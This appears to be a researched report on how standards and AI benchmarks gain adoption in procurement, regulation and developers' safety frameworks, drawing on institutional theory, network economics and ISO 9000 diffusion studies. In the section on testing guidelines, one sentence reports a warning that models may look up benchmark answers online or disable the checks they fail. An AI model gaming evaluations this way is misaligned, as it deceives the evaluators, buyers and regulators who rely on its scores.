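# How Standards and Benchmarks Gain Adoption in Procurement and Regulation

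## Standards, benchmarks and the three ways they become required

A standard is an agreed rule for making things or practices uniform across places and times. A benchmark, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that a community uses to compare systems. A few standards and benchmarks become conditions of sale or legal compliance, or part of a company's own safety promises. *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010), a review of the sociology of standards, concludes that many standards, and perhaps most, never catch on.

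Quality explains only part of the difference. Much also depends on the organisational setting, meaning the features of an organisation and its surroundings that affect uptake: who can impose a rule, who pays for following it, who checks compliance, how much discretion staff have, and which outsiders the organisation must satisfy.

### Four kinds of standard

Timmermans and Epstein distinguish design, terminological, performance and procedural standards. A design standard sets the properties of a thing. For example, freight companies agree on the dimensions of a shipping container, so the same container fits on a train, on a quay and in a ship's hold. A terminological standard fixes what words mean, as the International Classification of Diseases does for illnesses, so that officials can add up figures from different hospitals. A performance standard sets an outcome, such as a maximum complication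 rate for a surgical operation, and leaves the means open. A procedural standard specifies the steps to take under certain conditions, as a clinical guideline for treating diabetes does.

The European Union's (2024) regulation on standardisation defines a standard more narrowly, as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous use. A test that a university group or an AI company posts online falls outside this definition, however many people use it.

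A voluntary standard can still be very hard to refuse. Timmermans and Epstein list several ways other parties attach a reward or a penalty to one. Governments write it into regulation, trade organisations demand it for goods that cross borders, and outside payers tie professionals' fees to it. Toolmakers can also build a standard into their products. Significance testing, for example, spread through sociology largely because statistical software included it.

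### Benchmarks and testing guidelines

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as one or more datasets and a metric that together represent a task or set of abilities and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset might hold 1,000 photographs with the correct label for each, and the metric turns a system's answers into a single number, such as the share of photographs it labels correctly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses nearly the same definition but extends it to tests in which people interact with the system. Because the definition includes adoption by a community, a dataset and metric that nobody else uses are, strictly speaking, only a candidate benchmark, although most people call a new test a benchmark from the day it appears.

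Benchmarks started out as purchasing tools. As Raji and colleagues recount, buyers ran the same program on several computers to see which machine suited them, long before researchers used benchmarks to choose between algorithms. By 1976 the US government was using libraries of mock programs to procure computer systems. According to an older history cited in *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), public buyers relied heavily on standardised benchmarks because they had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, while private buyers cared more about profit and could settle for cheaper, less rigorous checks.

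AI benchmarks fall into two groups. Capability benchmarks measure what a system can do, whether useful or dangerous, and safety benchmarks measure whether it avoids harmful behaviour, for example by refusing dangerous requests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes between the two in its *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. The guide deals mainly with capability tests. It excludes adversarial tests of a system's safeguards and propensity tests, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way.

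A single set of questions can measure both capability and safety. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The data company Scale AI built it with CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), the AI evaluation centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested the capability of roughly 30 leading models, which were right about half the time, with the best right about 67% of the time. Scale also found a safety problem, in that models mostly answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use.

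In Timmermans and Epstein's scheme, a benchmark has most of the elements of a performance standard. It specifies an outcome and how to measure it, and developers can use any method to achieve it. But until somebody adds a required score, such as "at least 80% correct", a benchmark only ranks systems.

A testing guideline is a procedural standard, which sets out how to test but sets no target score. NIST released a draft of one, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wants adoption to be voluntary and expects sound evaluation to inform procurement. The NAAIMES guide builds on this draft. In August 2026, NIST (2026) released a further draft, NIST AI 200-2, and sought feedback from procurement specialists,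 among others.

The distinction matters once a contract or law cites one of these documents. A company can follow every step of a guideline and still report a low score, or reach a high score through careless testing. NAAIMES warns that models may look up benchmark answers online or disable the checks they fail, and that a model trained on the test items may score higher than it would on unseen ones. A buyer who wants a good system and a reliable measurement therefore has to ask for both.

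### Known, reported, required, decisive

"Adoption" can mean anything from a mention in a slide deck to a veto over a product launch, so this section distinguishes four degrees of it. A test is *known* when people in an organisation are aware of it and could run it or ask for it. It is *reported* when somebody runs it and presents the result to others, in a research paper, a product announcement or a bid. It is *required* when a rule backed by some consequence obliges somebody to run the test, disclose the result or reach a certain level. It is *decisive* when the result changes what an organisation buys, builds, permits or refuses. In principle, one can check whether a test was decisive by asking whether a different score would have changed the decision.

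Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, product development and policy. A low score could keep a model from being used, but a high score did not guarantee its use. Interviewees were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. For deployment decisions, however, those in product and policy work often found public benchmarks too far from their own use, and some built internal ones. All the interviewees were in the United States, and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks and referrals, so the study is better evidence that benchmarks can affect decisions in these ways than of how often they do.

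Tests do not always move through the four depths in order. An organisation can base a purchase on an internal test that no rule mentions, and a test that a contract requires can fail to change any decision. Adoption is nominal when an organisation claims or reports a standard, or holds a certificate for it, without changing decisions or practice because of it. This is possible wherever a test is merely reported or required. Adoption is substantive when it changes what an organisation buys, builds, permits or refuses, so it begins where a test becomes decisive.

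Firms can adopt a standard widely without changing how they work, as the quality-management standard ISO 9000 shows. More than 775,000 firms worldwide held a certificate in 2006. Yet according to research that Timmermans and Epstein review, many Japanese companies paid for the audit as a marketing move and went on managing as before, and some of their own officials thought of the certificate as an "empty shell". Organisation scholars call this gap between formal adherence and daily work "decoupling", and use "isomorphism" for the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike.

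People can depart from the letter of a standard and still use it to make decisions, as doctors do when they adjust guidelines to the patient. Timmermans and Epstein report a recurring and surprising finding that loose standards may work better than rigid ones. Adoption is nominal when the standard doesn't affect decisions, as when a company files its certificate and carries on as before.

### Three channels

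A test becomes required through three main channels: purchasing, law, and developers' own commitments.

In purchasing, a buyer writes the test into a tender or a contract. In a tender, a pass/fail requirement excludes every bid below a stated level, while an award criterion earns a bid points that the buyer weighs against other factors such as price. A contract can also give the buyer the right to run its own tests. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a draft US government clause of this kind.

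In law, a legislature or regulator refers to a test, or to an official standard that may contain one. The European Union relies on harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request. A system that meets such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must take it to satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers until shown otherwise. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act grants this presumption to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this moves the burden of proof onto public authorities. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard against the law and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

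The last way a standard or benchmark becomes required is through the developer's own commitments. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to tests and safeguards. A capability threshold is the level at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A framework may rely on a rule-out test, in which the developer takes a low score as evidence that the model has not reached the threshold but can conclude little from a high score.

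The three routes differ sharply in who has control. In procurement, a buyer can reject a bid, and in regulation, a public authority can enforce the law against an unwilling company. Under a voluntary framework, the developer sets the rule, pays for the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the policy.

### One score, three uses

Suppose a university group publishes FlaskBench, a hypothetical capability benchmark of 500 questions on laboratory chemistry. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and one company's new model scores 81.

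A public laboratory wants to buy a chemistry assistant and receives two bids. The company offers its model for €200,000, and a rival offers one that scores 90 for €260,000. If the tender has a pass/fail requirement of 85, the cheaper bid fails and the rival wins, but the rival gets no credit for scoring five points above the requirement.

The laboratory could instead make the score an award criterion, with up to 40 points for FlaskBench and up to 60 for price. Suppose a bid earns 40 times its score divided by 100, plus 60 times the lowest price divided by its own price. The company gets 32.4 + 60 = 92.4 points and the rival gets 36 + 46.2 = 82.2, so the company wins. It would have won with any score above about 55, so price alone decided the outcome over a wide range of scores, even though the tender required the test.

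Next, suppose that EU law requires laboratory assistants to be adequately accurate, and that a harmonised standard translates this into a FlaskBench score of at least 80. The company may ignore the standard and prove its model's accuracy by other means. If it uses the standard, its score of 81 earns the presumption of conformity by one point, and an authority that doubts the model has to make the case against it. If the 500 questions are a random sample of the chemistry that matters, the 95% margin of error around that score is about 3.4 points either way, so the model's underlying accuracy could well lie below 80. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report such uncertainty with their results, and another NIST document, NIST AI 800-3, works through methods for estimating it, using data from 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks. Whether the margin of error matters legally would depend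 on the wording of the standard.

Finally, under its own safety framework, the company uses FlaskBench as a rule-out test for help with chemical weapons. If the model had scored below 60, the company could have concluded that it had not reached the capability threshold. Because the model scored 81, the company cannot rule that out and has to strengthen its safeguards or look further, perhaps with a human uplift study, in which researchers measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with, say, an internet search.

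The company's interests also reverse. A bidder wants a high score and will prompt the model carefully to get one, but a company that has written a safety framework may prefer a low score. Low scores are easy to produce by accident or neglect, because a model looks less capable than it is if it refuses a third of the questions or is badly prompted. The NAAIMES guide therefore has a section on capability elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do before concluding that it cannot do something.

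### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how tests become required and when they become decisive. Theories of organisations come first because they predict who will adopt a standard and how sincerely. Statistical studies of how standards spread can check those predictions across many firms or countries, but a study that counts certificates will pick up adoption in name only as readily as real adoption. Histories of government-backed tests and technical standards follow single cases closely enough to show the order of events, including in cases that failed. Research on AI as a scientific field traces how a benchmark becomes the default there and how it loses that place. Interviews and audits provide the most direct evidence of whether a result changed a decision, though often with samples as small as Hardy and colleagues' 19. Purchasing rules, laws and developers' safety commitments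 establish exactly what somebody has required, but they cannot show on their own that anyone complied.

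## Theories of why organisations take up a standard

Theories of standardisation differ over how many organisations will take up a given standard (the breadth of uptake) and whether it will then affect what they do (the depth). A standard can have one without the other. For example, every AI developer might report a test that nobody acts on, while a single hospital might use another test to turn down a supplier.

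### Pressure from other organisations

Competition can make organisations alike, because a practice that cuts waste spreads as firms without it lose money. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* that the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main force behind this similarity. They studied the organisational field, which is a group of producers together with their main suppliers, customers and regulators. In frontier AI, the field would include the developers, the cloud companies that resell their models, large customers, outside evaluators and government offices. DiMaggio and Powell found it paradoxical that managers in such fields have sensible reasons for changing their own organisations, yet the organisations end up more alike.

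DiMaggio and Powell described three kinds of pressure on organisations. Coercive pressure comes from organisations that a company depends on, such as a ministry or a dominant customer, and from the expectations of wider society. If this is right, a company that earns most of its revenue from one buyer will adopt that buyer's test sooner than a company with many customers, whether or not the test is any good.

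Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who cannot tell which method works copy other organisations. Researchers distinguish between copying large or successful organisations, copying whatever most others do, and copying what seems to have worked. Only the last requires evidence about results. The theory therefore predicts the most copying where people know least, and testing AI systems for rare and serious harms fits that description fairly well.

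Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who trained together bring the same methods to different employers and keep exchanging ideas about their work. If tests spread this way, a company that recruits evaluators from a rival should start running the rival's tests even though no customer has asked for them.

In *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, Heugens and Lander (2007) pooled quantitative studies of mimetic, coercive and normative pressure in a meta-analysis. They found strong support for mimetic pressure and only mixed support for the other two. The weak result for coercion is surprising, and measurement may explain part of it. Studies usually measured coercion as a legal mandate or as dependence on another party's resources, and the second measure is much narrower than what DiMaggio and Powell had in mind. Heugens and Lander also found that the gains from conforming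 tended to be symbolic, such as a better reputation, and did not extend to benefits like lower compliance costs or a higher stock-market value.

In the original theory, isomorphism, the growing similarity among organisations, is a possible result of a practice's spread. A later review, *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, points out that many researchers treated it as the cause. If six AI companies all report the same benchmark, calling this isomorphism names the pattern without showing whether a buyer, a rival's example or a shared profession produced it.

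### Adoption for show

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguish an organisation's daily work from its formal structure, which includes its departments, programmes, policies and written procedures. In their account, much of this structure exists because outsiders regard it as the proper way to run things. They call such beliefs myths, meaning that people assume they are rational without checking their effect on the work. An organisation that conforms looks legitimate, which brings it money, support and a better chance of survival.

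One of their examples is econometric analysis, which makes a firm's plans more credible to investors and to customers such as the US Defense Department, even if nobody in the firm reads, understands or believes it. After a failure, managers can also use the analysis to show that they followed prudent procedures. An AI company could use a benchmark report in the same two ways.

General rules may not fit particular cases. A mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in the room. Different outsiders also make incompatible demands. An organisation that refuses to conform loses support. It could admit that its rules don't fit its work, but then it would also lose legitimacy, or it could promise reform, but that implies its present arrangements are wrong. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations commonly respond by decoupling, which means keeping the rule on paper, letting the work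 vary as it must, and not looking too closely at the gap between the two.

This theory predicts that organisations that depend on looking proper will minimise inspection and describe their goals in terms that nobody can check. Meyer and Rowan observe that schools play down measures of achievement and that public services avoid data on their own effectiveness. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government offices often accept credentials at face value, because a stable relationship suits them better than constant checking. The existence of an auditor therefore does not rule out decoupling.

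Decoupling does not require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan think that staff in decoupled organisations often work hard behind the scenes to keep things running, and they take no position on whether decoupling makes society worse off.

The theory predicts a much closer fit between an organisation's rules and its work where customers can easily judge the product. Buyers and governments can inspect every car, and a court can discredit a bad one, but a high-school graduate is harder to discredit. Similarly, a company that buys a coding assistant will learn fairly soon whether the code runs, but it cannot as easily see whether the model would refuse to help a poisoner. Safety benchmarks should therefore be more likely than capability benchmarks to be adopted in name only. However, a buyer who can judge the product directly may also have little need for a public benchmark.

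Meyer and Rowan warn against treating this difference as permanent, because organisations and the people around them keep redefining what counts as the product. American schools, for instance, moved from specific training judged by strict measures of efficiency to vaguer services judged by certification. A safety property that nobody can check today might become easy to check, and decoupling should then become harder to sustain.

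### Rules without command, numbers without trust

In *A World of Standards* (2000), Nils Brunsson and Bengt Jacobsson approached the subject from the issuer's side. They defined standards as "pieces of general advice offered to a large number of potential adopters" (quoted in Djelic and den Hond, *Introduction*, 2013). A trade association cannot give orders to a foreign manufacturer the way a manager can to an employee, so it publishes a standard. According to Timmermans and Epstein, Brunsson and Jacobsson argued that standards coordinate behaviour where states or organisations are too weak to coerce it.

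Standards should therefore be more common between organisations that do not control one another, especially across borders, than within a single chain of command. The guides from NIST and NAAIMES fit this pattern. If most standards turned out to come from bodies that could have issued orders instead, that would be evidence against the theory.

A standard-setter that cannot punish non-compliance needs help from somebody who can. Botzem and Dobusch (2012), in *Standardization Cycles*, emphasise the role of third parties, such as a multinational company that demands the standard from the firms it deals with. This also removes an apparent conflict with coercive pressure, since a powerful buyer can require a test written by a weak body.

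The same weakness allows rival standards to flourish, since anyone who may offer advice may offer competing advice. Djelic and den Hond find several standards side by side in most industries. Their symposium includes a comparison of social and environmental standards in three sectors, about two decades after private regulation of these matters took off. Forestry had ended up with roughly two dominant schemes, textiles remained fragmented, and coffee fell in between. None of the three had converged on a single standard, which any theory that predicts such convergence has to explain.

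In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement. If politicians, competitors or the courts suspect an official of favouritism, a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat is easier to defend than the official's opinion that one proposal is better. Porter contrasts the US Army Corps of Engineers, which made its cost-benefit rules stricter while opponents attacked its projects, with French state engineers, whose prestige allowed them more discretion.

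The thesis predicts that a purchasing office facing hostile legislators and litigious losing bidders will use published scores and fixed cut-offs, while a private firm that answers only to its owners will rely more on its own judgement. Public computer buyers do use benchmarks more heavily, as described earlier, but this is weak support for the thesis because their obligation to compare vendors fairly, a form of coercive pressure, would also explain the difference.

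### Putting a standard to work

These theories concern the decision to adopt a standard, but Timmermans and Epstein add that a good reason to adopt one does not guarantee that anyone will manage to follow it. They use the sociologist Madeleine Akrich's idea of a "script" to argue that every standard contains assumptions about who will use it, with what skills, motives and tools, and to what end. If one of these is wrong, the standard may fail or turn into something else. Even a small mismatch can cause failure. In 1999, NASA lost a $125 million Mars orbiter because of a mix-up between metric and imperial units.

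The script of an AI benchmark requires someone who can access the model, run it with suitable prompts and tools, and grade the answers. It also requires a decision-maker who knows how a given score should affect the decision. A town council with no technical staff can write the benchmark into a tender and still be unable to do what the script requires.

A standard also has to fit with the routines and other standards already in place. One study that Djelic and den Hond introduce followed an international accounting standard into France, Germany and the Netherlands. The standard had a better chance when it spread through existing national institutions than when it came with an attempt to copy the international standard-setter's own way of governing.

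Standards also depend on what Timmermans and Epstein call an "auxiliary support army" of technicians, auditors, monitors and consultants. Broadly worded standards such as ISO 9000 created work for consultants who interpret them and for certifiers, who need training and joint audits to keep their verdicts consistent. To maintain the volt, technicians carry some of the reference cells between laboratories by hand, because the cells must not be tipped more than 45 degrees, and then let them settle for up to four weeks. Each measurement disturbs the cell slightly, so a cell keeps its value best if people rarely use it. Benchmark questions also become less useful with use, as they circulate and end up in training data.

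This theory predicts that two organisations with identical incentives will adopt a standard to different depths if only one has the staff and equipment the standard assumes. The prediction would be wrong if money or penalties alone could close the gap.

As noted earlier, loose standards may work better than rigid ones, because no written rule covers every case and users have to fill gaps and make repairs. A standard that allows some of this can survive in settings its designers did not foresee.

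A standard can also fail because it gives the people implementing it too much freedom. UNIX was an obvious candidate for a standard operating system in the 1980s, but so many designers produced their own versions that it no longer offered the prospect of compatibility across computers. Similarly, a testing guideline that lets evaluators choose their own prompts and tools will remain usable as models change, but two companies that follow it may produce scores that cannot be compared.

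Timmermans and Epstein conclude that standards need to balance flexibility against rigidity. This is hard to dispute but also hard to test, because one can always say afterwards that a failed standard was too loose or too tight. It becomes a prediction once somebody specifies what has to stay uniform. A buyer comparing bids needs comparable scores, but a developer deciding whether its own model is dangerous may benefit more from a test that staff can adapt to that model.

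### Network effects and lock-in

Economists have a rival explanation, network effects, which does not depend on legitimacy or imitation. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed these effects in 1985. Some products, such as the telephone, become more useful to each user as other people adopt them. A shared test works similarly if its value lies in comparing results.

Suppose ten AI developers could each report results from the same test. Each gains 1 for each of the others that reports, and pays 3.5 to run and publish the test. A developer that joins when *n* others are reporting nets *n* − 3.5. No developer starts alone, because the first to report would lose 3.5, even though each would net 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 if all ten reported.

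Now a large buyer requires four of them to report. At first each of the four loses 0.5, because it has only three others to compare itself with. But a fifth developer, which is not required to report, would gain 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 by joining. The sixth would then gain 1.5, and so on up to the tenth, which would gain 5.5. After that the buyer could drop the requirement and no developer would want to leave.

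If the buyer had obliged only three suppliers to report, a fourth would have lost 0.5 by joining, so uptake would have stopped at three. Those three would each have lost 1.5, and they would have stopped reporting as soon as the obligation lapsed. Obliging one more supplier raises the number of adopters from three to ten. Expectations can have the same effect as an obligation, because any supplier confident that four others will report will do so voluntarily.

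The same arithmetic can keep a poor test in place. A better test might cost the same but be worth 1.5 for each other developer that reports it. If each developer reports only one test and all ten switch, each nets 10 instead of 5.5. A developer that switches alone goes from 5.5 to −3.5. The fourth to switch would still be worse off than if it had stayed, with a benefit of 4.5 from the three already on the new test against 6 from the six still on the old one. The fifth would be better off, by 6 to 5. All ten therefore stay with the worse test unless somebody can get four developers to switch first.

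The usual example of lock-in, from Paul David in 1985, is the QWERTY keyboard, which stayed in use because typists learned the layout that offices had and offices bought the layout that typists knew. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that when each adoption makes the next more attractive, small early accidents can decide which technology wins, even if it isn't the best. Political scientists have extended the idea to institutions. Beckert's *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* summarises their argument that an established institution gives resources to people who then have reason to defend it.

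The theory predicts a threshold effect, in which uptake stays near zero and then jumps. Steady growth, one adopter at a time, would be evidence against it, at least where developers face similar costs. When organisations only report scores, the theory does not predict how deeply they adopt the standard, because all ten developers in the example could get their 5.5 without changing any decisions.

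This account also relies on many assumptions, including some about the buyer. Botzem and Dobusch argue that such accounts struggle to explain why fields with similar benefits from coordination end up with different results, partly because the accounts neglect differences in power. Historians cited by Timmermans and Epstein report that electrical firms standardised quickly, while the fragmented chemical industry did so only after mergers. This may be because a few firms coordinate more easily than many, or because large firms impose their own designs. The example is consistent with both explanations.

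Botzem and Dobusch add a feedback loop between writing a standard and spreading it. Comparing Microsoft Windows with international accounting standards, they distinguish "input legitimacy", which a standard gains by letting affected parties help write it, from "output legitimacy", which it gains by being useful. They argue that a standard spreads more readily if its writers can revise it in response to users, and that a well-established standard can stay in use even when people begin to question who wrote it.

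### Where the theories disagree

Imitation and network effects are especially hard to tell apart. With both, an organisation is more likely to adopt a test once many others have, so researchers who count earlier adopters may mistake one for the other. Because this count is a common measure of imitation, the strong support for mimetic pressure in Heugens and Lander's meta-analysis may partly reflect network effects.

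Better evidence would come from cases where the two theories give different predictions. Suppose developers all report a test under the same name but run it with such different settings that the scores are not comparable. If they report it for the network benefit, reporting should decline because that benefit has disappeared. If they are copying each other, reporting could continue because everyone still appears to be doing the normal thing. Or suppose the most admired of the ten developers drops the test. If the others had been copying that developer, some should follow. In the network example they would keep reporting the test, since each still has eight others for comparison and a net benefit of 4.5.

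Porter disagrees with Meyer and Rowan about how organisations respond to distrust. Porter argues that suspicious outsiders push officials to bind themselves to a number, which then determines the decision. Meyer and Rowan argue that an organisation under scrutiny displays whatever reassures people and avoids evaluation that might embarrass it. Which response occurs probably depends largely on whether outsiders can see how the score led to the decision. A losing bidder who has the scoring formula can recalculate the result, but nobody outside an AI company can check how a benchmark score affected a decision to release a model if that decision was made in a private meeting.

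Theorists are similarly split over professionals. DiMaggio and Powell expect them to spread standards, while Porter's thesis implies that a profession with enough prestige will resist fixed rules. Meyer and Rowan treat delegation to professionals as a way to keep managers from inspecting the work, whereas Timmermans and Epstein think professional improvisation often keeps a standard usable. These views are partly compatible, since evaluators might carry a test from company to company and still refuse to put its score above their own judgment.

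### Whether institutional theory can fail

A common objection to the sociologists' theory is that it can explain any outcome. If organisations adopt the same test, sociologists can call it isomorphism when the test is used and decoupling when it is ignored. If organisations adopt different tests, sociologists can say they were under different pressures.

Beckert argues that the pressures DiMaggio and Powell identified can make organisations and states less alike as well as more alike. Power alone does not predict which will happen. The United States used its power after the Second World War to impose democratic reforms on Germany and Japan, while colonial powers had at least as much control over their colonies but kept institutions there quite unlike those at home.

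His remedy is to state the conditions in advance. He expects power to produce similarity when the stronger party wants it, when the existing institutions have lost credibility, and when local people are willing and able to put the new model into practice. He expects entrenched local arrangements to preserve differences. This answers the objection only if researchers measure those conditions before they know the outcome. Otherwise, they can always decide later that an institution that collapsed had already lost its credibility.

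Heugens and Lander's meta-analysis is also evidence against the objection that every result counts as a success, because it found only mixed support for two of the three pressures. This only partly answers it, since defenders can still blame poor measures for the unfavourable results.

Researchers can also test for decoupling, provided they measure the written rule and the actual work separately. Meyer and Rowan proposed experiments, including one to test whether banks lend more to firms that attach econometric projections to their plans, and whether the effect is larger in societies where such projections are common. In an equivalent experiment for AI, researchers would show purchasing officers identical products with and without a benchmark report, then change the score to see whether the officers' choices changed.

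Applied to five features of an organisational setting, the theories commit themselves to roughly the following predictions.

| Feature of the setting | Breadth of uptake | Depth of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| A strong buyer | *Coercive pressure:* wide among suppliers that depend on the buyer. *Network effects:* wide among other developers too, once enough suppliers have to report. | *Decoupling:* shallow if the buyer cannot judge the product, deeper if it can. |
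| Outside distrust | *Porter:* wide among officials with weak standing, narrow among those whom outsiders trust. | *Porter:* deep, because officials bind themselves to the number. *Decoupling:* shallow, because the number is mainly there to reassure. |
| Professional discretion | *Normative pressure:* wide if the profession teaches the standard. *Porter:* narrow if the profession has the prestige to refuse fixed rules. | *Decoupling:* shallow, because managers do not inspect professional work. *Script:* deep if professionals can adapt the standard and still keep its essentials uniform. |
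| An independent checker | *Brunsson and Jacobsson:* wider if buyers or regulators act on the checker's verdict. | *Decoupling:* shallow if the checker accepts paperwork, deeper if it inspects results. *Script:* deep only if the organisation also has the staff and tools to comply. |
| Interdependence | *Network effects:* close to all or nothing, depending on whether early adopters reach the threshold. | *Network effects:* deep where products must work together, no prediction where organisations only report scores. |

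## Statistical studies of how standards spread

Researchers can test some of these predictions by recording when each member of a population of cities, hospitals, firms or countries adopted a standard, then estimating which features of their settings were associated with adoption. This method is better suited to comparing many adopters than to studying any one of them in detail.

### Early and late adopters

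An influential early study by Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) examined civil service reform in American cities between 1880 and 1935. Reformers wanted cities to hire by examination instead of giving jobs to the winning party's supporters. Some states required their cities to do this, while others let each city choose. Tolbert and Zucker found that the reform spread quickly in states that required it and gradually elsewhere, as one would expect from coercive pressure.

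Among cities that had a choice, characteristics such as size and immigrant population helped to predict adoption until about 1915, but not afterward. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters were trying to solve particular administrative problems, while later ones adopted civil service rules because people had come to see them as the proper way to run a city.

Neither finding is conclusive. States with strong reform movements may have been the most likely to pass a mandate, and their cities might have adopted quickly without one. The change over time could also appear without any growth in legitimacy. Suppose 50 cities have a serious patronage problem. In 25 of them, the council is willing to act, and 20% of the cities that have not yet adopted do so each year. Party machines run the other 25, where the rate is 2%. Another 50 cities have no such problem and adopt at 4% a year.

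At the start, the cities with the problem adopt at an average of 11% a year, nearly three times the rate of the rest. Ten years later, only about 3 willing cities and about 20 run by party machines have yet to adopt. The average rate among them has fallen to 4%, so the problem no longer predicts adoption, even though no city's reasons have changed. A researcher with no data on party machines could easily mistake this for the rise of a norm.

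*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals to examine which form of total quality management adopters chose, as well as when they adopted it. Total quality management is a set of methods that staff use to measure and keep improving their own processes. Early adopters tailored the methods to their hospitals and gained efficiency, while later adopters took the version that had become normal and gained legitimacy instead.

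Late adopters may have had practical reasons for taking the normal version. For example, consultants might by then have been selling a ready-made programme for less than it cost to design one. Still, the result is hard to explain if late adopters differed from early ones only in being slower.

### ISO 9000 across countries

Much of the statistical work is on the quality-management standard ISO 9000, because a worldwide survey has counted its certificates by country since the early 1990s. To get a certificate, a firm documents its procedures and pays an outside auditor, called a registrar, to check the documents and whether the firm follows them. The certificate covers the firm's processes, not the quality of its products. Certification took from nine months to more than two years, and in 1996 it cost the average firm about $187,000.

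*Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) reports that the number of ISO 9000 certificates worldwide rose from 46,571 in September 1993 to 271,847 in December 1998, while Britain's share fell from 60% to 22%. Guler and colleagues thought a purely technical explanation for this spread was unlikely, because certification was costly and the evidence of its benefits was mixed.

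Guler and colleagues analysed 468 country-years of data from 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. They used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that range from zero to tens of thousands. The model included a separate term for each country to account for lasting national differences, so the estimates rest mainly on changes within countries. They measured pressure from the state by government consumption as a share of the economy, pressure from multinationals by the stock of foreign investment, and professional knowledge by technical publications on production and quality.

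They also built two measures of influence between countries. The first, cohesion, measures direct trade ties. It multiplies each trading partner's certificates in the previous year by the square of that partner's share of the country's trade, then adds up the results. Squaring the share gives extra weight to the dominant partner. A country that does 60% of its trade with a partner holding 5,000 certificates and 40% with one holding 1,000 scores 0.36 × 5,000 + 0.16 × 1,000 = 1,960.

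The second measure, role equivalence, captures competition. It is high when countries that trade in the same kinds of goods hold many certificates, even if they never trade with one another. For example, two exporters of car parts might copy each other for fear of losing customers.

The table shows the approximate effect of a 10% rise in each measure, calculated from the coefficients of the full model. The last column shows the results of a check in which Guler and colleagues applied ordinary least squares, a simpler method, to the logarithm of the count.

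| Measure that rises by 10% | Change in certificates | Significant in main model | Significant in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government consumption (share of GDP) | +4.5% | Yes | No |
| Foreign investment (share of GDP) | +3.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Technical publications per person | +0.2% | No | Not reported |
| Cohesion: certificates among close trading partners | +7.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Role equivalence: certificates among countries trading in the same goods | +1.4% | Yes | No |

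The results for multinationals and trade ties are therefore more robust than those for the state and for imitation of competitors. Guler and colleagues attribute the two failures to the simpler method, which makes assumptions that count data violate. They may well be right, but an effect that depends on the choice of model deserves less weight. Government consumption is also a rough measure of buying power, since it includes spending on schools and hospitals.

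The result for professional knowledge is weak evidence against normative pressure. A country's stock of expertise changes little in six years, so a model based on changes within countries has little variation from which to estimate its effect. When Guler and colleagues used a model that also included differences between countries, technical publications became highly significant.

There is more direct evidence that buyers applied pressure. Guler and colleagues cite a 1991 survey in which more than half of large firms in five European countries required certified supplies. In the mid-1990s, the US Departments of Defense and Energy and NASA, among other agencies, decided to accept ISO certification for their suppliers.

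Trade ties are harder to interpret because they could transmit coercive, normative and mimetic pressure, and Guler and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may capture several of these at once. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* examines a popular account in which European firms sought certificates first and then required them of suppliers abroad, after which the standard spread to other firms in the suppliers' countries. The first step would be coercion. The second could be imitation, or more coercion if exporters passed the demand on to their own suppliers, and a national count of certificates would rise in the same way in either case.

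*Uneven geographies of organizational practice* (Neumayer and Perkins, 2005) studied 130 countries from 1995 to 2001. Its wider coverage helps address the omission of countries that Guler and colleagues had to leave out for lack of data, which were poorer on average than those they kept, but it does not separate the mechanisms. Researchers need data on firms to do that. Anderson, Daly and Johnson (1999) compared 514 certified firms in the United States and Canada with 1,965 uncertified ones. According to Guler and colleagues, the study found that regulation, customer requirements and earlier use of total quality management were all associated with certification.

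In 2005, Nikolaus Beck and Peter Walgenbach studied German mechanical engineering firms to find out whether technical efficiency or outside expectations better explained the adoption of ISO 9000. Studying a single industry keeps differences between industries, such as machine tools and health care, from being mistaken for differences in social pressure, but the answer may hold only for that industry.

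### When a common cause looks like imitation

A regression that uses last year's adopters to predict this year's can make one firm appear to follow another when both are responding to the same customer. Suppose a carmaker tells two suppliers in different countries that they must hold a certificate within three years. The first finishes in nine months, and the second, which has more sites to document, takes two years. Because the second adopts about a year later, the regression will show it following the first, even though neither knew what the other was doing.

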